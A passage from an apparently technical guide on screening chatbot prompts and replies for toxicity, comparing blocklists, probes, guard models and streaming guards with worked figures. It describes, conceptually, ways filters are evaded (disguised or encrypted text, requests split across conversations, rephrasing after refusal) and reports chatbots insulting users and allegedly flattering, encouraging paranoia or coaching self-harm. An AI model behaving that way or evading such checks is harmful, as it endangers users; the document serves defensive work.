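| Retrieved pages | Insults, or instructions aimed at the model | Remove the passage or use another page |

The model can usually do without one retrieved page, but removing a user's own file often makes the request pointless. Somebody who uploads a threatening letter and asks what to do about it needs the chatbot to read the threat. A rude message can also contain a fair request, as with a customer whose parcel was late. The developer can let such a message through and instruct the model to stay polite.

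A blocklist is the fastest detector, but Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* that one containing "kill" will block a question about killing cancer cells. A small classifier costs a little more to run and takes the surrounding words into account. A guard model can follow written rules and read a whole conversation, but it costs more and is slower.

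A probe on the main model's activations takes less compute than screening the prompt with a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that the main model computes these activations anyway as it reads the prompt.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real conversations unlike the training examples, the probes scored a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one more than 91% of the time. They did about as well as a medium-sized language model used as a monitor. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes on a Gemma 3 model outperformed separate language models and guard models. High stakes and toxicity are different, so a developer would have to train and test a probe on abusive prompts. A company that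 rents a model usually can't see the activations a probe needs, so it can't use one.

A detector that uses little compute works well as a first filter for one that uses more. Suppose 10,000 of a million messages are abusive requests, and a probe catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other messages. It then passes 108,500 messages to a guard model, which catches 90% of the abusive requests it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless messages. Together they catch 8,550 abusive requests and wrongly flag 4,950 harmless messages, or 0.5%, while the guard model processes only about one message in nine. The guard model can't catch abusive requests that the probe misses, so the probe needs a low threshold for flagging messages.

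### Where input filters help most

Blocking a prompt saves the computation needed to write a reply and avoids having to remove a partly written toxic reply from the user's screen. Methods that act while the model is writing can be much slower. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, which adjusts the probability of every token using two extra models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. It increased the time GPT-2 took to write a short continuation from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

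Input filters also screen the prompts that assistants handle worst. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave toxic and non-toxic prompts to several open models and scored the replies with Perspective. The table compares two base models with the assistants made from them.

| | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
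|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 79.3% | 4.7% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but several are higher than the expected maximum toxicity reported for the same model, which is impossible for an average. They are more likely to be the share of prompts or replies above some threshold. Readers can therefore compare rows within the table, but can't compare these figures with GPT-2's results.

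The gap in toxic reply rates between toxic and non-toxic prompts is much wider for the assistants than for GPT-2, which makes input filtering more useful for them. If 2.9% of prompts are toxic, as in *ShareChat*, a perfect filter would prevent about 42% of toxic replies at the Llama assistant's rates. It would prevent only about 9% at the rates estimated earlier for GPT-2, which were 8.1% on toxic prompts and 2.6% on others. These figures are rough because the test prompts were fragments of web text rather than messages to a chatbot.

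### Toxic replies to harmless prompts

Even with that perfect filter, GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts would have remained 0.48. Surana and colleagues recently measured single continuations directly and found that 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of at least 2.6%.

Newer models produce toxic text less often, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ran 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each through two small base models. Most prompts were very unlikely to produce toxic text, but some still did. They then masked parts of those prompts to find the trigger, and hiding a single word was usually enough to bring the toxicity below their threshold.

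How often harmless prompts lead to harmful text depends on what counts as harm. The six base models tested in *Towards Safer Pretraining* continued 9.6% of harmless openings with text that promoted hate, misinformation or another of the paper's five categories of harm. Prompts can also be prejudiced without being rude, and many ToxiGen prompts would pass a filter for rude language. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four small assistants gave toxic responses to 34% to 40% of a set of ToxiGen prompts.

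Commercial assistants have also given abusive replies to ordinary requests. In January 2026, a user asked Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao for help with code and got replies such as "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" According to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), the user said that the prompts contained no prohibited or sensitive language and that the insults came twice within two hours. Tencent apologised and called the incident a "low-probability anomaly". TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that the company ruled out user actions as a cause.

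The following month, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year greeting image and, after he tried several times to change it, got one with an obscene insult in place of the greeting. Tencent blamed abnormal output during a multi-turn conversation, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). If these accounts are right, the prompts in both cases contained nothing for an input filter to flag. Such failures seem to be rare, but Yuanbao has tens of millions of daily users.

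Milder cases may be more common. In August 2026, a TechRadar writer reported in *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* that ChatGPT had used strong profanity in a chat about a television series before the writer had. The writer had already typed "God damn", though, so the prompt may have encouraged it. *ShareChat* found that conversations in which users were more toxic also had more toxic replies on every platform it measured, but this correlation doesn't show whether the toxicity began with the user or the model.

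### Comments and chatbot messages are different

Many toxicity classifiers were trained on comments, where abuse is usually a direct insult. Chatbot users more often ask for something. "Please write a poem that will make my neighbour ashamed of his accent" is a polite request for an abusive poem, and little in its wording resembles an abusive comment.

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the messages and found 7.1% toxic, including some that were friendly in tone. Lin and colleagues then tested existing detectors and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on several datasets.

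| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| HateBERT, built for online abuse | 77.3% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 19.0% | 57.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 37.2% | 50.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% |

Perspective missed more than 97% of the toxic messages. HateBERT caught most of them, but about 15 of every 16 messages it flagged were harmless. Training a classifier on real chatbot messages helped far more than training it on the six older datasets combined. Giving the classifier Vicuna's reply along with the message raised recall only from 68.7% to 69.2%, so waiting for the reply helped little.

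Perspective's failure was partly due to the threshold. It was almost useless for making final decisions at 0.7 but worked well as a first stage at about 0.04. Lin and colleagues had used it this way to reduce their labelling work, treating any message that scored below the lower threshold as harmless. This missed only one of the 48 toxic messages in their trial sample, and it spared them from reading 61% of the messages in the first part of the collection.

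These results are from 2023, and both services have changed since then. *Optimus* (2025) tested them on other collections of toxic language and reported average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's service. On ToxicChat, their F1 scores had been 5.3% and 20.6%. The datasets and Perspective's threshold differed, so the higher scores don't show how much either service improved.

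Guard models built for chatbots can still miss many unsafe prompts. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) tested three Llama Guard models on prompts that pupils might write, and they caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe ones. All three let through a request for the answers to science questions before an exam. A definition of harm that includes cheating is much broader than toxicity. Guard models are not usually built to detect cheating, so a school would have to add it to the list of harms.

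High benchmark scores don't guarantee good results on new messages. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one guard model's accuracy fell from 91% on public test prompts to 34% on newly written ones. A developer should label a few thousand messages from the product, including some that the filter passed, and measure recall on those.

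### The same words from different people

Suppose three users each send a prompt containing the sentence "You're a parasite and nobody would miss you." A victim wants advice on how to respond, a moderator wants to know whether the sentence breaks a forum's rules, and an abuser wants a crueller version. A classifier that relies mainly on offensive words will give all three prompts similar scores because they contain the same insult.

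*Towards Safer Pretraining* describes the same confusion over news reports of hateful statements. Blocking every prompt that quotes abuse would turn away people seeking help with it and the moderators who remove it.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) instructs language models to judge whether a statement is harmful in its context, and labels the context, statement and reply separately. To test Perspective on the same examples, the researchers joined the three texts without indicating who had written what. Developers can give a guard model clearer instructions, such as to judge what the user is asking for and ignore the wording of anything the user quotes.

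The guard model can't check whether a user really is a moderator, but often it doesn't need to. Telling users that a message breaks the rules does no harm even if they lied about why they asked, while writing a crueller version of the message could do harm whoever asks for it. When the purpose is unclear, the developer can let the model answer and then check the reply.

### Requests spread over several messages

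A user might mention that a colleague called Dana stammers, ask for a limerick about a phone call, and then ask the chatbot to make the caller Dana and the limerick funnier. A filter that reads each message separately would probably pass all three. ToxicChat can't show how often this happens, because it contains only opening messages.

The simplest remedy is to screen the whole conversation after each message, but the amount of reading grows quickly. Over 20 messages of equal length, the filter reads the equivalent of 210 messages instead of 20. The developer can reduce this by storing calculations from earlier turns or checking only recent messages, although a short window might leave out the earlier mention of Dana's stammer. A probe has an advantage here because it uses calculations the main model has to do anyway.

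Guard models also need training examples in which the risk emerges as the conversation develops. *UniGuard* (2026) generates such conversations, each 5 to 12 turns long. In some, a user keeps rephrasing a request after the assistant has declined it. The labels describe the assistant's behaviour over the whole conversation, so a harmful request that the assistant handles well isn't counted as a failure.

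*CompanionSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama Guard model for companion chatbots on 16,846 examples covering 13 kinds of harm. About 62% of its 857 test examples were unsafe, a far higher share than in most products, so precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic than on that test.

Reading the whole conversation doesn't help if the user splits a request across several conversations. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that someone can ask for harmless parts separately and combine them into something harmful. A filter could catch this only by linking the conversations, which means keeping records of what each user has asked.

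### Proofs that some harmful text will pass

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic filters, which check for patterns such as words on a list, from semantic filters, which classify text by what it means or does. Checking for a pattern is easy, but they prove that no semantic filter can be right in every case. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove further limits using assumptions from cryptography. One such assumption is that there are time-lock puzzles, messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to open.

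| Theorem | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues on programs | The filter must judge every possible program by what it does, with no limit on memory | No algorithm can always give the right answer |
| Glukhov and colleagues on outputs | The model can disguise text in any reversible way, and the user may know how to reverse it when the filter doesn't | A filter that must treat disguised harmful text as harmful has to allow everything or nothing |
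| Ball and colleagues on prompts | The filter is much faster than the model and can't see its internal workings, and time-lock puzzles exist | For some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones |
| Ball and colleagues on cooperating models | The model shares a secret with malicious users or has a public encryption key, and standard cryptography is secure | Even filters with far more computing time fail |
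| Ball and colleagues on outputs | The harm is hard to judge from the text, and time-lock puzzles exist | Some harmful outputs are indistinguishable from safe ones, even for a filter that runs longer than the model |
| Ball and colleagues on rewriting prompts | A hidden watermark can survive the filter's edits | For some models, rewriting doesn't remove the harmful request |

Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on outputs covers texts of limited length, so it is closer to real use than their theorem on programs. They don't prove a similar theorem for inputs. The theorem on outputs doesn't apply if a developer allows only replies from an approved list, but that restriction removes most of what makes a language model useful.

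Both theorems on outputs matter less for toxicity than for dangerous information, because a disguised insult hurts nobody until someone decodes it, and that person is most likely to be the user who asked for the disguise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it usually is with open abuse. They give the less obvious case of a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients, where even a careful reader might miss the harm.

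The theorem on prompts depends on the filter being much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The second point is stronger. Running a second large model takes a lot of compute, but a developer can run it on only the few prompts that a lightweight detector has flagged.

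Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Probes are a partial exception to their theorem because they use the model's internal activations and so benefit from the computation the model has already done. The theorem doesn't rule probes out, but that doesn't prove they work.

### Why the theorems don't give a failure rate

The theorems show that a filter can fail, but a developer also needs to know how often it will. The share of harmful prompts that a filter misses is:

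miss rate = sum over harmful prompts *x* of (share of harmful prompts that are *x*) × P(filter misses *x*)

The theorem on prompts shows that, for some models, the last term is close to 1 for certain prompts. It does not show how common those prompts are, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Suppose a filter misses 10% of ordinary harmful prompts and every specially disguised one. Its overall miss rate is 10.01% if one harmful prompt in 10,000 is disguised, and 55% if half are.

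The theorems therefore matter most when determined people search for prompts that get past the filter and share them. They explain little about the failures in ToxicChat, where Perspective missed ordinary, unencrypted requests and a classifier trained on better examples caught most of them. Virus scanners have a similar theoretical limit, since no program can correctly judge what every other program will do, but people still find them useful.

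Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating harmful use as a security problem, by controlling who can use a model and monitoring what they do with it. For a public chatbot, that could mean limiting an account after repeated abusive requests, even if the filter caught only some of them. If the filter catches each request with a probability of 50%, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a one in a thousand chance of missing ten in a row.

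## Screening replies before the user sees them

An input filter has nothing to flag when a toxic reply follows a harmless prompt, as seems to have happened with Yuanbao. A developer can catch such replies by checking the model's output, either while the model writes or after it finishes.

### Banning words during generation

A word ban sets the probability of every listed word to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they still add up to 1:

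new probability = old probability ÷ (1 − total probability of the banned words)

If a model continues "The referee is a complete" with a certain swear word 30% of the time and with "idiot" 20% of the time, banning the swear word raises the probability of "idiot" to 29%. The ban partly replaces one insult with another.

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with a public list of profanity and slurs. On toxic prompts, the toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25) fell only from 0.88 to 0.81. By the earlier arithmetic, the share of continuations that were toxic fell from about 8.1% to 6.4%, so roughly four-fifths of the toxic text remained. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.43.

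They also tried a milder method that learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic text and makes the toxic ones less likely instead of impossible. It did about as well on toxic prompts (0.80) and slightly better on the others (0.39). Like a blocklist, it ignores context.

### Choosing among several drafts

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested an output filter that chose among up to four drafts, accepting one outright only if a classifier scored its toxicity below 0.01. They trained this classifier on a public collection of comments instead of using Perspective, so that the same program wouldn't both choose the drafts and grade them.

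The filter lowered the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts. For the non-toxic prompts, the lowest average rate of toxic outputs consistent with the results fell from 2.3% to 0.2%. A threshold of 0.01 is extremely strict, but if the filter wrongly rejects a draft, the only loss is the time it takes to write another.

A simple model shows what to expect from such a filter. Let *t* be the share of drafts that are toxic, *m* the share of toxic drafts that the filter misses, and *r* the share of clean drafts that it rejects. Then:

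toxic share of accepted replies = *tm* ÷ [*tm* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*)]

If 20% of drafts are toxic, and the filter misses 10% of those and rejects 5% of clean ones, then out of 1,000 drafts it passes 20 of the 200 toxic ones and 760 of the 800 clean ones. About 2.6% of accepted replies are therefore toxic. If the system generates a new draft after each rejection, it needs 1.3 drafts per reply on average and rejects four in a row about 0.2% of the time. After four rejections, a fixed apology is safer than the least bad draft, because 82% of rejected drafts are toxic.

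### Why the true figure is usually worse

The 2.6% figure holds only if every draft has the same chance of being toxic, whatever the prompt. At the other extreme, one prompt in five might always produce toxic drafts and the rest never do so. The overall share of toxic drafts would still be 20%, but redrawing on a bad prompt would only give the filter more chances to miss a toxic draft. If the system apologises after four rejections, 7.9% of the replies it accepts are toxic. If it returns the lowest-scoring draft instead, 20% of its replies are toxic, the same as with no filter.

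The calculation also assumes that the filter misses 10% of toxic drafts, whatever kind of toxic text the model writes. In practice, the toxic text that a model still writes after training may be the kind that the filter tends to miss. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts are toxic. Of these, 16 are open insults, of which the filter misses 2.5%, and 4 express contempt politely, of which it misses 40%. The average miss rate is 10%. The developer then trains the model using a similar classifier, which eliminates the open insults but leaves the polite contempt. Only 4% of drafts are now toxic, and with a miss rate of 10% the developer would expect 0.4% of accepted replies to be toxic. The true figure is 1.7%, because the filter misses 40% of the remaining toxic drafts.

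Models and the filters that screen their replies often have a common origin. Alibaba's Qwen team built its guard model, Qwen3Guard, on its Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), other Qwen models labelled much of the training data, and a Qwen base model wrote unsafe replies for that data. A Qwen assistant could easily make some of the same mistakes as Qwen3Guard about what is harmful.

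Because of this risk, the team had two other models grade the small assistant it trained with Qwen3Guard. WildGuard, another open guard model, rated 98% of the assistant's replies safe, while a larger Qwen model rated 87% safe. The gap shows how much a safety figure can depend on the grader. A developer can avoid relying on any of these models by having people label a sample of the assistant's own drafts, including some that the filter accepted.

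### Guiding each token with a classifier

Instead of throwing away a finished draft, a system can use a classifier to influence each token as the model writes. The method combines the model's probability for a token with the classifier's estimate that the text will be harmless if that token comes next:

P(token | text so far, harmless) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(harmless | text so far + token)

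After the words "At the depot," the shop's chatbot might give "genius" a probability of 30% and "and" 70%. If the classifier estimates a 10% chance of a harmless reply after "genius" and a 95% chance after "and", multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.03 and 0.665. Dividing each product by their sum lowers the probability of "genius" from 30% to about 4%.

Applying the formula exactly would mean running the classifier on every possible next token, and the model Welbl and colleagues used had 32,000 of them. The steering method PPLM avoids this by using a classifier's gradients to adjust the language model's activations before it picks a token.

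Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.49 for PPLM on toxic prompts and 0.81 for the word ban, but the figures aren't directly comparable because PPLM had only 10 tries per prompt. With 25 tries, its figure could have been as high as 0.81. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, PPLM lowered the probability only from 0.87 to 0.76, while choosing among drafts lowered it to 0.31 and using both lowered it to 0.23. The comparison isn't entirely fair to PPLM, which relied on a much simpler classifier, but choosing among drafts is also easier to set up and works with any model.

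### What a guard model reads and returns

The classifiers in those experiments did not consider the user's question. "Yes, do it today" is good advice after "Should I water the tomatoes?" and bad advice after "Should I slap my brother?" A guard model reads the prompt and the reply together, so it can tell the two cases apart.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full input for Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters. The input starts with an instruction to check for unsafe content, followed by the list of harms and the conversation. It ends with an instruction to assess only the last message from the user or the assistant. The developer includes the user's message in either case and adds the assistant's reply only when checking that reply.

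The guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its answer. If it writes "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the harms it found, such as S10 for hate.

A program that acts only on the first line ignores the probability the model gave that answer. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes how to get a score from the previous version by taking the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first token. If that probability is 0.3, the printed answer will probably be "safe", but a service for children with a threshold of 0.2 would still block the reply. The threshold can also differ between prompts and replies. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies.

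| | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A list of harms and the conversation | A safety policy, a list of harms and the conversation | A policy that the developer writes and the text to check |
| Harms | 14 by default | 8 for replies, plus attempts to override the model's instructions for prompts | Whatever the policy covers |
| Output | Safe or unsafe, then codes for the harms | Safe, controversial or unsafe, then the harm, and for replies whether the assistant refused | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
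| Decision | The first line, or its probability compared with a threshold | The label, with "controversial" counted as safe or unsafe | The verdict at the end |

None of Llama Guard's 14 default categories of harm covers ordinary rudeness. The categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and code interpreter abuse. The hate category covers only attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability, so "Try reading the tracking page next time, genius" breaks none of the default rules. Qwen3Guard's list includes insults and offensive language under "unethical acts". A developer who uses Llama Guard to stop toxic replies has to add a category for insults, which Meta allows, and then test whether the model applies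 it well.

Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", is for text that some services would allow and others wouldn't. To find examples, the team trained a strict version and a lenient version of the model, and labelled a text controversial when the two versions classified it differently. A developer can run the guard in strict mode, which blocks controversial text, or in loose mode, which lets it through.

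### Guard models that reason from a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is trained on examples that people labelled under a policy, without being given the policy itself. To change the policy, a developer has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can rewrite the policy and use the new version immediately.

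Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one way to run the model of that name. The policy goes into the system prompt, and an added instruction tells the model to end its answer with either VIOLATION or SAFE, so a program can read just the last word. Developers can also use ready-made policies, such as the ones OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced for services that teenagers use.

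The written reasoning can help a developer find a badly worded rule, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning may contain invented content and doesn't always reflect the policy the model was given.

### How well guard models perform

Most studies report F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Qwen team compared guard models on seven English collections of replies, which cover many harms besides toxicity. The table gives the average and the results for the collections on which most guards scored lowest and highest.

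| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1 | SafeRLHF | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 65.9 | 52.6 | 83.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 67.5 | 42.5 | 88.9 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 78.1 | 57.6 | 86.2 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 79.9 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.6 billion | 81.6 | 66.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 8 billion | 83.6 | 70.5 | 92.1 |

The averages for Qwen3Guard here are slightly lower than the published ones, which use whichever of its two modes did better on each collection. A developer has to pick a mode without knowing which will do better. Using the better mode for each collection hardly changes the average for replies, but it raises the larger model's average on prompts from about 86 to 90. With either mode fixed, the larger model would have scored slightly below PolyGuard, an existing guard that scored 87.

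In results from 2026, the gaps between guards are smaller and their order is different. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average scores over prompts and replies of 84.9 for a new model called LLaDA-Guard, 84.8 for WildGuard, 82.8 for Qwen3Guard and 75.8 for Llama Guard 4. WildGuard scores below Qwen3Guard in the Qwen team's tests but above it here, so differences of two or three points probably depend more on the choice of tests than on the guards. Small guards can score nearly as well as large ones. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard with only 0.3 billion parameters scored 82.7 on replies, against 84.1 for the largest Qwen3Guard, and took as little as one-sixteenth of the time that guards based on large language models needed.

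F1 can also hide how many harmful replies a guard misses. In *ExpGuard* (2026), the original Llama Guard from 2023 missed an average of 58% of harmful replies across public tests, and the stricter of two guards called Aegis missed 21%. All three guards missed a larger share of harmful replies than of harmful prompts. In the example with 20% toxic drafts, raising the miss rate from 10% to 21% would double the toxic share of accepted replies, from 2.6% to 5.2%.

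OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger model. Accuracy on each individual policy is higher than these scores. If a test involved ten policies and the mistakes were independent, 46% would mean getting each policy right about 93% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better on a particular harm, so a developer who has that many examples and wants to block only insults may not need a reasoning model.

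### Checking a reply as it streams

Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it. An ordinary guard model classifies the finished text, so the developer has to hold the reply back or risk showing the user something the guard will reject seconds later.

Holding back a reply until it is complete can make the user wait. The timings in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) imply that Llama 3 needed about 10 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters and 100 with 70 billion. For a 500-token reply, the user would wait about 5 seconds with the smaller model and 50 with the larger one. Sending the unfinished reply to an ordinary guard every 32 tokens shortens the wait, but the guard has to reread everything so far each time, so it reads a total of 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token reply.

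The streaming version of Qwen3Guard keeps its earlier calculations, so it reads each token only once. Small classifiers attached to its last layer classify the reply again after every token. To train it, the Qwen team had to find where each unsafe reply became unsafe. They cut the reply off after each token and had several models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the unsafe part if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge agreed that the text up to that point was already unsafe.

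A guard that checks a reply after every token has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would stop 39% of harmless 500-token replies. Qwen3Guard therefore acts only after two flagged tokens in a row, which would cut that figure to about 0.05%. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so the benefit is smaller than this calculation suggests.

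The streaming version scores about two points lower on F1 than the version that reads whole replies. In 813 unsafe replies where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, its first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. It was slower when the text included the model's reasoning, catching about two-thirds of cases within the first 128 tokens.

Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard, StreamGuard, to predict harm before it appears. For each unfinished reply in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and Qwen3Guard scored all 16 for harm. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. If a reply begins "People from that village are all" and Qwen3Guard gives 14 insulting continuations a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, the target is 0.875, even though the unfinished reply contains no insult yet.

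On the same 813 replies, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, and the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size flagged 89.9%. StreamGuard missed 4.9% entirely, and Qwen3Guard missed 7.9%. In 91% of these replies, the first sentence was already unsafe, so the test provides little evidence about replies that become unsafe much later. StreamGuard was also trained on Qwen3Guard's scores and may miss the same kinds of unsafe content.

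Predicting harm earlier leads to more false alarms. When the researchers trained StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average, it flagged 95.1% of the replies in time, but it also wrongly flagged 6.8% of a set of harmless replies with alarming vocabulary, up from 4.5%. Such a guard might cut short a reply that begins with a common prejudice in order to refute it.

These streaming guards took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, a little less than even the smaller Llama model needed to generate a token. A guard running alongside the model can therefore keep up, delaying each token by no more than a hundredth of a second. The larger burden is the computation needed to run a second model throughout every reply.

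In these tests, "in time" means before the sentence ends, and by then the user may have read most of an insult. A developer can prevent this by holding back each sentence until the guard has checked it. For sentences of 20 tokens, the delay is about 0.2 seconds with the smaller Llama model and 2 seconds with the larger one. If the guard flags a sentence, the system can delete it before the user sees it and have the model try again from the end of the previous sentence.

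### Combining layers

Welbl and colleagues combined draft selection with filtered training data. The table gives toxicity probability on toxic prompts.

| Training documents kept | One draft | Up to four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 85% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 57% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 22% | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Combining draft selection with the mildest corpus filter halved the toxicity figure that draft selection had achieved alone. The strictest filter halved it again but discarded most of the corpus. For a model with a good output filter, the mild corpus filter seems the better choice.

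The two layers also seem to have caught different failures. Based on the calculation for 25 tries, the strict corpus filter alone cut the rate of toxic continuations from 7.8% to 2.1%, and draft selection alone cut it to 1.5%. If each layer had cut the rate by the same factor in combination as it did alone, the result would have been about 0.39%. The observed rate was 0.33%. However, toxic text that Perspective failed to recognise could pass the corpus filter and also go uncounted in the scores.

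OpenAI combines layers to save computing. For self-harm and biology, a small classifier with high recall picks out the relevant conversations, and a larger internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, examines only those. In some cases, Safety Reasoner works while the user is reading, and the system intervenes if it finds a problem. This avoids a wait but means some users will see part of a harmful reply. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing.

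### Polite replies that do harm

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents or friends.

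No court has ruled on these claims. As Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight lawsuits are not eight independent investigations. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is less dangerous. According to Uko in *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*, an earlier investigation by 42 attorneys general, which also covered the chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, was gathering information.

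Reply filters are poorly suited to catch the kind of harm the complaints describe, whatever the courts decide. Suppose a user writes that the neighbours have hidden a microphone in the kettle, and the chatbot answers, "That must be frightening. You're right to trust your instincts." The reply is kind, contains no insult and fits none of Llama Guard's 14 harm categories. A reply that agrees with a grievance, which the Elevate benchmark tests for, can be just as polite.

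A developer could write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that forbids confirming a user's belief in a secret plot without evidence, which would probably catch the kettle reply. But the guard cannot check whether there really is a microphone, and an overly broad policy would also flag support for someone whose former partner is stalking them. One sympathetic answer is unlikely to convince anybody of a plot, but forty in a row over several weeks might, and a guard that reads only the latest exchange would find nothing to flag in any of them. Training the assistant to question such beliefs gently is more promising than blocking replies, because blocking leaves a user in distress with an error message instead of a better answer.

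### Harm that depends on the reader

Some replies are harmless or harmful depending on what the user does with them. Many people find it helpful to write a furious letter and then throw it away. If 1,000 users ask for such a letter and 10 would send it to the person it insults, a filter that blocks every letter prevents 10 harmful messages and refuses 990 people who wouldn't have sent theirs. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because the letters in both groups may be identical.

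The guard can only use clues from the conversation. If a request includes the other person's address or asks for a version they can't trace, the user is more likely to send the letter. Without such clues, the developer has to consider both how bad the harm would be and how often it would happen. An insulting letter does limited damage, so most services could reasonably allow it. The same odds of harm would be unacceptable for instructions that could get somebody killed.

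### Models that anyone can download

Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip all these checks. For the model that Welbl and colleagues trained on the most strictly filtered data, removing the filter on draft replies would raise the toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 0.08 to 0.41, still below the 0.87 for the model trained on unfiltered data.

Publishing a guard model alongside the main one helps companies that want to run a safe service, but it doesn't stop users who want toxic text, because they can run the main model without the guard. OpenAI acknowledges that it has a similar lack of control over gpt-oss-safeguard. It designed that model to label text, but anyone can run it as a chatbot, so OpenAI also tested how it behaves in conversation. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights should likewise measure the model's toxicity with every outside filter switched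 off.

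## Choosing how strict to be

A developer with a good filter still has to choose its threshold. The right setting depends on how common harmful messages are, how bad each kind of mistake is, and what happens to a message after the filter flags it.

### One filter at two settings

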